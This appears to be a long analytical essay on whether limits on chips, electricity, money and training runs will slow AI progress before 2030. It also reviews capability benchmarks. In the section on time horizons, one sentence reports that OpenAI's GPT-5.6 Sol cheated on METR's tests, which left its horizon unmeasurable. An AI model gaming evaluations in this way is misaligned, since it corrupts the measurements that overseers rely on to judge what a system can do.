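Taken literally, the claim that performance per cost peaked around 2018 is false. Dettmers's one-off features explain only some of the gain. The GB300 is no faster than the GB200 at 16 bits, and it scores higher because Nvidia added circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. But the GB200's speed exactly doubles each time the precision halves, so its score of 1.76 also holds at 16 bits. That is 2.7 times the A100's score, and none of the increase comes from using shorter numbers. The first three features on his list can't explain it either,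 since Nvidia's chips had fast 16-bit arithmetic and HBM in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017.

These figures use theoretical top speeds and the prices buyers paid, which include Nvidia's large profit margin. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88, mainly because Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners instead of a market price. Competition could therefore make computation cheaper for buyers even if chips stopped improving.

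### Shorter numbers and energy efficiency

Dettmers has a stronger case that chips have little left to gain from using shorter numbers. As a rule of thumb, halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's speed, and it also halves the data that memory has to deliver. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, so it makes a chip about eight times as fast. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and shortening it further would leave too few for most uses. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) concludes, as Dettmers does, that designers have already made most of the easy gains and have little or no room below 4 bits.

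Estimates of progress without this help vary. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that speed per chip at 16 bits grew by 36% a year. Epoch AI, in introducing its database of AI hardware, put growth in raw operations per second at only about 20% a year and counted the gains from tensor cores and shorter numbers separately.

How much Rubin improves on the H100 depends heavily on the precision chosen. The 8-bit and 4-bit speeds for Rubin are NVIDIA's specifications for a data centre with 40,000 of the chips, divided by 40,000. The power figure is early guidance reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*.

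| | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ | 4.0 |
| 8-bit FLOP/s | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 8.8 |
| 4-bit FLOP/s (training) | no 4-bit circuits | 35 × 10¹⁵ | |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) | 3.35 | 22 | 6.6 |
| Power (watts) | 700 | about 1,800 | 2.6 |

At 16 bits, Rubin does four times the work of an H100 but draws 2.6 times the power, so its energy efficiency is only about 1.6 times as high, an improvement of 12% a year. That is far below the 40% a year that Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found for earlier chips at the same precision. At 8 bits, however, Rubin's efficiency is about 3.4 times as high, an improvement of 36% a year.

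Nvidia has evidently prioritized shorter numbers, which makes sense because AI companies now use them for much of their work. The circuitry for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so giving up some 16-bit speed makes room for much more 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's correction for precision is therefore incomplete. It assumes that halving the bits doubles the speed, but Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

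Designers can't repeat this shift indefinitely. Once most AI work runs at 4 bits, further progress has to come from more transistors, better designs and faster memory. If speed per chip then grows by 20% to 36% a year, a chip in 2030 will be about 2 to 3.5 times as fast as one in 2026. Better chips alone would close only a small part of the fortyfold gap in training compute implied by Cotra's middle estimate. The rest would have to come from more chips or better algorithms.

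### Gains at the level of the rack

A Blackwell rack links 72 GPUs, while the older standard server linked eight. In the larger group, each chip can hold a smaller part of the model and use it for more requests at a time. This reduces the memory problem from the worked example.

Patel and colleagues used an open benchmark to compare these racks with other systems. Nvidia and other suppliers gave them access to the machines. When each user received 60 tokens per second, a chip in the GB200 rack produced nearly three times as much text as a similar Blackwell chip in an ordinary server. At 130 tokens per second, the advantage almost disappeared, because batches at that speed are small enough for eight chips to handle and the rack's other connections no longer help much.

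The GB300 rack delivered up to 65 times the performance of a well-tuned H100 system when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers. These figures come from the most favourable points on the curve, where the H100 system does especially badly, so they overstate the typical gain. But even typical gains seem much larger than the improvement in arithmetic. In a separate test of AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, Forkast reports that the GB300 rack could run about 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200.

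Dettmers accepts that such gains are valuable and disputes only how long they can continue. The jump from eight linked chips to 72 does look like a one-time gain, and Rubin's first rack also links 72 GPUs. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Useful work per unit of arithmetic was therefore still rising quickly in 2026. These figures give no sign that rack-level gains will end in 2027, though they don't rule it out.

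### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu answered Dettmers within days in an essay, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu is a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president at Together AI, a company that rents out AI computing power and sells software for using it efficiently. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20% of the chips' theoretical arithmetic speed, and that inference often uses less than 10%. He also argues that the models in use in late 2025 had been trained on older hardware, so they did not yet reflect what the newest chips could do.

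If a training run uses 20% of its chips' arithmetic capacity, full use would make it five times as fast. Training at 4 bits instead of 8 could double the speed again, at least on Rubin. The two gains would multiply to a factor of ten, the "next order of magnitude" that Together AI promises. But nobody reaches full use, because chips lose time exchanging data and waiting for one another. Raising utilisation from 20% to 40% would double the speed, or quadruple it if 4-bit training also worked well. A fourfold gain is worth having, but engineers can make it only once, as with the features on Dettmers's list.

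The figure for inference is weaker evidence of room for improvement than it seems. In the worked example, even an ideal program serving one user would leave more than 99% of the arithmetic capacity idle, because memory limits its speed. Low utilisation therefore shows that software has room to improve only if the memory is idle too. Together AI also has a commercial reason to stress unused capacity, because its business is helping customers use it.

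Patel and colleagues provide some independent evidence of how much better software can improve a chip's performance. Software improvements roughly doubled the throughput of AMD's newest chips on one model in less than two months, and did the same for Nvidia's B200 at some speeds in about four months. Over a similar period, the H200's results on one common set-up did not change. The software for that chip had matured, and the chip was already performing close to the theoretical peak for the task. Fu is right that new chips start out with a lot of unused capacity, but less of it remains as programmers learn to use the chips.

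Dettmers's point about older hardware concerns timing. Epoch AI found that new number formats took three to four years to spread widely in past cycles. Nvidia introduced 4-bit arithmetic with its Blackwell generation in 2024, so AI companies might not get the full benefit until 2027 or 2028. Even if Dettmers is right that numbers shorter than 4 bits have no future, AI could still gain from 4-bit arithmetic for much of the period up to 2030.

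The two men discussed their essays in January 2026 on an episode of The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck, *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026). Dettmers again stressed the overhead of moving data, and Fu stressed the unused capacity of chips. These positions are compatible, because engineers can make much better use of a chip even if its successors improve slowly. Fu's reply therefore shows that AI can get more from hardware for some years, but not that hardware will keep improving.

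### The slowing of Moore's law

For decades, designers could count on fitting more transistors on a chip, a trend known as Moore's law. The extra transistors didn't make the chip hotter, because smaller transistors needed proportionally less power, a related pattern called Dennard scaling. Dennard scaling broke down in the 2000s, and the speed of ordinary processors later levelled off.

Moore's law has also slowed, according to Hennessy, and the time between manufacturing generations is growing. Semiconductor companies planned their progress in a joint roadmap for about 25 years, then gave it up as too hard. Memory is improving more slowly than arithmetic circuits. The memory cells used in caches no longer shrink as fast as the rest of the chip, so adding cache takes up valuable space. HBM has about 15 times the bandwidth per channel of ordinary memory modules, but it does not shorten the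 wait for any single piece of data.

Designers responded by specialising. An ordinary processor uses much of its energy and area for selecting and scheduling instructions, while a TPU or a modern GPU applies the same operation to huge blocks of numbers. Specialisation kept AI chips improving quickly after progress in general-purpose processors slowed. Hennessy thinks the first decade of specialisation is nearly over and that its "easy gains" are "largely harvested". He looks to new algorithms, models and chip designs, along with better manufacturing technology, for further gains. One possibility is stacking circuits, which shortens the distance data travels but makes the chip harder to cool.

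His diagnosis is close to Dettmers's, and it is worth taking seriously because he has spent his career designing processors. He has also long chaired Google's parent company, which develops TPUs, so he has little commercial reason to understate what such chips can do. Yet he does not rule out AGI. In his slides, he suggests "5-10 years", with a question mark, and asks whether there is a better model for general intelligence than today's neural networks. Someone can accept nearly everything Dettmers says about chips and still expect better algorithms to make up for the chips' limits.

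### The physical floor

How much further chips can improve depends on how far they are from the limits of physics. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimated that processors would reach this limit within 15 to 60 years if their efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years. Efficiency has since doubled more slowly, so reaching the limit would take longer.

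Practical chips will run into difficulties well before the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues estimated the best efficiency that conventional chips could reach by adding up two costs. One is the energy for switching transistors. To store a bit reliably, a transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum, and a single 4-bit operation might switch anywhere from 30 to 3,000 transistors. The other cost is the energy for charging the wires between them:

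energy per operation = capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

Shrinking transistors does little to reduce the first term. Capacitance per metre stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022, so designers have to save energy by using shorter wires, fewer wires, or a lower voltage.

Nobody knows how far each quantity can fall, so Ho and colleagues gave each a wide range and sampled many random combinations. Their central estimate of maximum efficiency is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, which they convert to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of an H100. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five in either direction, or about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. Rubin has similar room to improve. It performs 35 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second at 1,800 watts, so the central estimate is still some 240 times its efficiency.

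If efficiency improved by 40% a year from the H100's 2022 level, it would reach the low end of the range around 2033 and the central estimate around 2038, so physical limits would not stop chips from improving before 2030.

It is unclear whether engineers can get near the limit. In the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, the spacing between transistors shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, and the voltage falls from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts. By their formula, those changes cut the energy for charging wires by a factor of about 1.7, so most of the 207-fold improvement would have to come from changes that are not in the roadmap. The estimate is also optimistic about memory, because Ho and colleagues based wire length on the short connections inside an arithmetic unit. This leaves out most of the energy needed to fetch data from further away, which is Dettmers's main concern.

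They also left out several technologies that could get around the limit, including computing with light, doing arithmetic inside memory, and reversible computing. A reversible computer never erases information, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum for the energy it uses. Its circuits would have to recover the energy stored in each transistor instead of losing it as heat. In 2012 AMD used a related idea to recycle energy in a processor's clock circuit, and *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* reports that this cut total consumption by 24%. But Ho and colleagues consider a fully reversible processor very hard to build with conventional technology, because designers would have to rework the circuits so that signals arrive at exactly the right time.

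## Whether the supply of chips and electricity can keep growing

If chips improve at the rates above, one made in 2030 will be only about 2 to 3.5 times as fast as one made in 2026. Most of the growth in computing power before 2030 must therefore come from making more chips and finding the memory, buildings and electricity to run them. Premise 3 of the hardware argument is that this supply cannot keep growing as it has. The premise is true over a few decades, because the supply cannot triple every year for that long. The dispute is about how soon growth will slow, and by how much.

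### How fast computing capacity is growing

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. A million of Google's TPU v7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were running by then, since new chips take three to six months to install.

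In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That average includes the rush for chips after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI's October 2026 update separates the two periods and finds that growth slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between two generations of chips, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, the newer generation, by July. The 2.5-fold figure is the better guide to the next few years because it excludes the initial rush.

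This growth comes from both better chips and more of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and the performance of each chip both growing 1.6-fold. In 2023, the number of chips mattered much more. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 152,000 AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and 690,000 a year later, 4.5 times as many, while the average chip became only 1.4 times as powerful.

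Spending figures give a similar estimate. The hyperscalers, the large technology companies that own most of the data centres, have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. If each dollar buys 49% more performance every year, as it did between 2023 and 2025, the computing power they buy grows about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49).

Training compute has grown faster than the world's stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. AI companies could expand their computing power faster than the world's stock grew partly because they started with a small share of it. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, but even the 2025 figure was only 10% to 15% of the AI computing power in operation.

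That share cannot rise forever. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's.

### A forecast from 2024

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run could be by the end of the decade. They gave a separate central estimate for each of four constraints.

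| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chip manufacturing | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays in communication between chips | 3 × 10³¹ |

Epoch AI concluded in "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. Such a run would be about 10,000 times as large as the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

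Two years later, the supply of chips and electricity is on or ahead of schedule. Sevilla and colleagues expected the largest data-centre campuses to draw between 1 and 5 gigawatts by 2030, and Epoch AI reports that the campus Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, already has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. They also estimated that about 100 million H100-equivalents might be available for training in 2030. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year from 20 million, it will pass 100 million in late 2027, although no single training run could use the whole stock.

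The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, the record would have to grow about threefold a year, slower than the historical rate. But there is little data on the closed models released since early 2025, so outsiders can't tell whether the record is still growing that fast.

### Memory and packaging

The last stages of production already limit the supply of AI chips. An AI processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers join to it through advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and HBM, more than the manufacture of the processors themselves, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. SK Hynix, a leading maker of HBM, expects the memory shortage to last through 2030.

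The shortage is affecting customers. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply.

Chip production can grow quickly even during a shortage, which means only that buyers want more than the factories can make. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, when packaging and HBM were already the bottlenecks. If SK Hynix is right, those bottlenecks will hold growth below what buyers would pay for until the end of the decade, but its forecast doesn't imply that growth will stop.

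Newer chips also do more arithmetic for each gigabyte of memory. Rubin has 3.6 times as much memory as the H100 but 8.8 times the speed at 8 bits, so the same amount of HBM supports about 2.4 times as much arithmetic. However, this higher ratio of arithmetic to memory lowers utilisation.

### Electricity

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full power would take about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. To get this figure, it multiplied the rated power of all the chips by 2.5 to allow for servers, networks and cooling. Actual use is probably somewhat lower, since chips seldom all run at full power and some are not yet installed.

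How quickly this demand grows depends on two rates:

yearly growth in power = yearly growth in computing capacity ÷ yearly growth in energy efficiency

OpenAI's growth gives an estimate of the second rate. Its data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power roughly quadrupled, so each watt did about 4 ÷ 3, or 1.33, times as much work every year. The largest single data centres suggest a slightly higher gain of about 1.4-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months.

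If efficiency improves 1.33-fold a year and computing capacity grows 2.5-fold, power demand grows by 2.5 ÷ 1.33, or about 1.9-fold a year. Starting from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, five years of such growth gives about 700 gigawatts. The result is very sensitive to the growth rate:

| Yearly growth in computing capacity | Yearly growth in power | Power needed at the end of 2030 (gigawatts) |
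| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3-fold | 2.5-fold | 2,800 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 700 |
| 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 230 |
| 1.6-fold | 1.2-fold | 75 |

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected that data centres worldwide would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. The 2030 figure is equivalent to an average of 108 gigawatts and includes the many data centres that have nothing to do with AI.

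The table gives peak capacity, while the IEA's figure is an average. Assuming the chips draw 70% of their full power on average, the 700 gigawatts of capacity would draw an average of 490 gigawatts. That is more than four times the IEA's total for all data centres and about 15% of the electricity the world used in 2024. At 3.3-fold growth, AI would use over 60% of that 2024 total. Nobody will build that much generation in five years, so the growth rate of 2022 to 2025 cannot last until 2030. Even the slower rate since 2024 looks very hard to sustain that long.

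If AI gets half of the 108 gigawatts that the IEA projects, and chips again average 70% of full power, the chips' peak demand can rise to about 77 gigawatts. That roughly matches the bottom row of the table, where computing capacity grows 1.6-fold a year. So even if the IEA is right, the world would have about ten times as much AI computing power at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2025.

A tenfold increase in computing power matters for the level claim because it could close the gap between the largest training runs and Cotra's middle estimate. That estimate is forty times a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but only about eight times a run as large as Grok 4's, so a run ten times larger than Grok 4's would exceed it without any further improvement in algorithms. A shortage of electricity could therefore slow growth sharply and still leave enough to close the gap.

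The IEA's figure may also prove too low. If the trend since 2024 continued, AI's peak demand would pass 77 gigawatts in mid-2027. OpenAI alone expects to have capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts that year, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

### Grid connections and local opposition

A region can have enough electricity and still be unable to deliver it to a particular site. New power plants also have to wait for permission to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) found that the typical American plant completed in 2023 took nearly five years from connection request to commercial operation, up from less than two years in 2008. A data centre can go from empty land to operation in under two years, so some developers generate their own power with gas turbines on the site instead of waiting.

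Local opposition can stop a data-centre project. Data Center Watch, which tracks such opposition in the United States, counted $64 billion of projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, of which $18 billion were blocked. Worldwide spending on AI infrastructure is much larger, now approaching $1 trillion a year, and a developer refused in one county can often build in another, or abroad. OpenAI, for example, plans a site in the United Arab Emirates with the equivalent of two million H100s by 2028. Opposition would become a tighter constraint if state or national governments, rather than county boards, began refusing projects, because developers would find it much harder to build elsewhere.

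### Money

Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to come close to $1 trillion in 2026, which would be nearly 1% of the world's annual economic output. In the United States, investment in computing infrastructure rose from 0.7% to 1.4% of GDP during the AI boom.

Companies have so far paid for most of this growth from their profits, but they are nearing the limit of what profits can cover. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on their savings. A later analysis of Anthropic's expansion concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of the year, and investors readily lend to companies growing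 that fast.

Extending the spending trend to 2030 shows its limit. At 70% growth a year, $1 trillion in 2026 becomes $1.7 trillion in 2027, $2.9 trillion in 2028, $4.9 trillion in 2029 and $8.4 trillion in 2030, which is 7% or 8% of the world's present output. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers did not believe him. The trend would require more than that in 2030 alone.

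All this is only enough to keep the world's computing power growing 2.5-fold a year. Once the leading AI companies can no longer increase their share of that total, it would have to grow faster for them to sustain their own fourfold annual growth. Epoch AI calculates that worldwide AI spending would then have to more than double every year, which it considers possible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

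Of all the constraints, finance depends most on what AI can do. Spending trillions of dollars on AI systems is reasonable if they are doing work worth trillions in 2028, but investors could stop long before the money runs out if revenue disappoints. A sceptic who relies on this limit therefore has to assume that AI will not become very valuable in the next few years, which is part of what the sceptic is trying to prove.

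### Longer lead times

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors won't commit the money for a thousandfold increase in training compute all at once, because nobody knows how much the resulting system would earn. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next one.

Companies have to wait longer for larger amounts of computing power. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A data centre costing $3 billion takes one to two years, and one costing $10 billion to $30 billion, with its own power plant, takes two to three. At $300 billion, the industry needs new chip factories, which take even longer. Epoch AI's rule of thumb was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had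 a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment around 2030. Accounting for the longer waits moved that date to about 2035.

The argument is sensible, but growth has not yet slowed as it predicts. When Epoch AI made it, OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI then planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. The companies seem to be ordering the next round of equipment before they know what the last round will earn. Construction has also moved faster than assumed in the 2025 analysis, which put Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030. More recent Epoch AI data show Hyperion as the world's largest AI data centre in January 2028, with the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s.

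Plans for the next two years show some sign of slower growth in the size of the largest data centre. It had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. If its size kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about five million by January 2028, well above the 3.7 million planned for Hyperion by then. The doubling time is about ten months between xAI's Colossus 2, planned to have 1.1 million in July 2026, and Hyperion eighteen months later. These figures are only a rough guide, because a company could still announce a larger site and planned dates often slip.

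### The limit on one training run

Even with enough chips and power, a company might not be able to use them all to train one model. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a single training run can get before the chips spend too much time exchanging data.

Training proceeds in steps, one for each batch of text, and the chips have to combine their results before starting the next step. A company can add chips by giving each one a different part of the batch, but beyond what is called the critical batch size, the network learns little more from a larger batch. The company can also divide the network among more chips, but each chip then has less arithmetic to do between exchanges of data, so the exchanges take up more of the time.

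Delay, or latency, sets a harder limit. Data has to pass through the network's layers in order, and each layer takes some minimum time however many chips share the work. A larger network usually has more layers, which raises the minimum time for each training step, and needs more text, which requires more steps. If training has to finish in three months, the time available for each step eventually falls below that minimum as networks grow.

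Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that, with H100s and 2024 training methods, utilisation would start to fall above 10²⁸ FLOP, and a run above 10³¹ FLOP would be infeasible at any price. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would reach the first threshold in 2027 and the second in late 2031. With threefold growth, the dates would be 2028 and 2034. Companies may therefore have to pay for some wasted computation before 2030, but they are unlikely to reach the second threshold by then. Larger batches, networks with fewer, wider layers, or faster connections would raise both thresholds.

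These thresholds apply only to a single run. A company can spread a thousand research experiments, or a million copies of a finished model, over as many data centres as it likes, because they need little communication with one another.

### If compute growth slows

The constraints on power and money make a slowdown likely some time between 2027 and 2030. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated what this would do to time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. Horizons and compute both grew at fairly steady exponential rates in recent years, and the three assume that the ratio between those rates will hold:

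future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

Growth here is measured in doublings per year. Suppose compute has been growing fourfold a year, which is two doublings, while horizons doubled every six months. If compute growth drops to twofold a year, or one doubling, horizons will take twelve months to double. The projection of future compute uses OpenAI's forecasts of its spending to 2030 and assumes that growth then continues at the rate of the final forecast year.

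The delays are small for milestones that models would reach before the slowdown and large for later ones. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate that models would reach a horizon of one month, at an 80% success rate, about seven years later than if the trend continued. The delay is shorter at a 50% success rate because models reach any given horizon sooner at that lower standard, so more of the growth happens before the slowdown.

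The weak point is the assumption of proportionality. Compute, research staff and algorithms all improved together over the period, so we cannot tell from the data how much each contributed. The formula also implies that horizons stop growing if compute does, which rules out self-sustaining acceleration from the start. If better algorithms depend on ever more compute (premise 4), the formula gives a good estimate of what happens, but it can't be used as evidence for that premise.

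Some forecasters conclude that either AI will become able to automate its own research by around 2030, or progress will slow considerably and automation could take much longer. Progress depends on compute, money and researchers, and the world cannot sustain the current growth rate of any of them. The chance of a breakthrough in any year should be highest while these inputs are growing fastest.

This seems right about the odds in a given year, but "decisive" is too strong. Slower growth from a very large base still adds a great deal of hardware. If the world's stock of computing power has been growing 2.5-fold a year and manufacturers then ship the same amount of new computing power every year, the stock still rises by 60% in the first year and reaches 2.8 times its original size after three. A company that first automated its research in 2033, late by the forecasters' reckoning, would have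 far more chips to run its automated researchers on than it would have had in 2028.

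## What the growth of AI capabilities shows about hardware limits

A slowdown in chip supply would matter less if existing chips can already do more than sceptics think. People who reject the level claim often argue that existing chips can, because AI systems on ordinary hardware keep reaching levels of ability that sceptics said were out of reach. Dettmers's 2015 estimate implies that matching one brain would take a million H100s. No company runs a single copy of a model on nearly that many chips, yet models now sometimes finish software projects that would take a professional two working days.

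How far this undermines the hardware argument depends on what the tests measure and where the improvement came from.

### Time horizons

Most tests of AI models are useful for only a few years, because the best models soon answer nearly every question. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, gets around this by using human working time as a common scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. For most tasks, it takes an average of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

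chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ H)ᵇ)

H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The exponent b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the AI works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their colleagues at METR (2025) found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and found a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days, or a little over four months. The first five values below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and METR added the sixth in May.

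| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The last two values are much less certain than the others. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes a METR researcher who called the measurement "extremely noisy". To find the point where a model starts to fail, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model can't do, and it is running out of them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only five of the 228 tasks as 16 hours or longer.

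When METR added Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert also reports that METR could not produce a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on the tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. Time horizons therefore show very fast growth up to early 2026, but we can't use them to determine whether growth has sped up since.

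### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, combines scores from many benchmarks. It assumes that each AI model has some capability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. It can compare two models that were never given the same test if other models were given both tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

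On this scale, Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126 in March 2023, o1 at 143 in December 2024, Claude Fable 5 at 162 in June 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. The best score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Between GPT-5 and Astra the rate was about 16 points a year, but the difference between 14 and 16 is too small to mean much, since the 90% interval for a single model such as Fable 5 is about six points wide.

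By a rule of thumb in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. A slope of 14 points a year then means 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's figure.

### Two benchmarks that fell in 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, while the best AI model at release scored 0.5%. The foundation reported scores of 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

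On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that passes a game to the model and carries out its moves. That harness used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, so the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The 37-point gain is still relevant to the hardware argument because it came from changing the software around the same model, perhaps with some additional computation.

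Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it issued a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives scores of about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Fable 5. In September, Astra solved all but one of the problems (97.6%), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

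The corrections explain little of this rise. If 42% of the original 50 problems were impossible to answer correctly, 29 sound ones remained. Solving two or three of those would give a score of 7% to 10%, far below 97.6%.

OpenAI's tests suggest that newer models can also do more in less time. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These results are self-reported and the times are simulated, so they don't establish that Astra uses less computation.

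All of this happened on conventional chips, which is strong evidence against the idea that difficult reasoning needs a different kind of hardware. It is weaker evidence about how many chips an automated researcher would need, since playing games and solving mathematics problems involve only a small part of what researchers do.

### Dettmers's forecast, one year on

In December 2025, Dettmers predicted that AI scaling would last one more year, or perhaps two. The highest ECI score that month was 155, for GPT-5.2 Pro. Astra scored 167 nine months later, so progress was slightly faster than the trend. The supply of hardware also kept growing, by about 2.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI.

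The one-year version of the forecast therefore looks wrong, but the two-year version runs until the end of 2027. It would gain support if the ECI slope fell to, say, half its current value while AI companies kept multiplying their training compute through 2027, or if companies stopped building larger clusters because the results no longer justified the cost. If the ECI kept rising by 14 points a year through 2027 and into 2028, that would be strong evidence against it.

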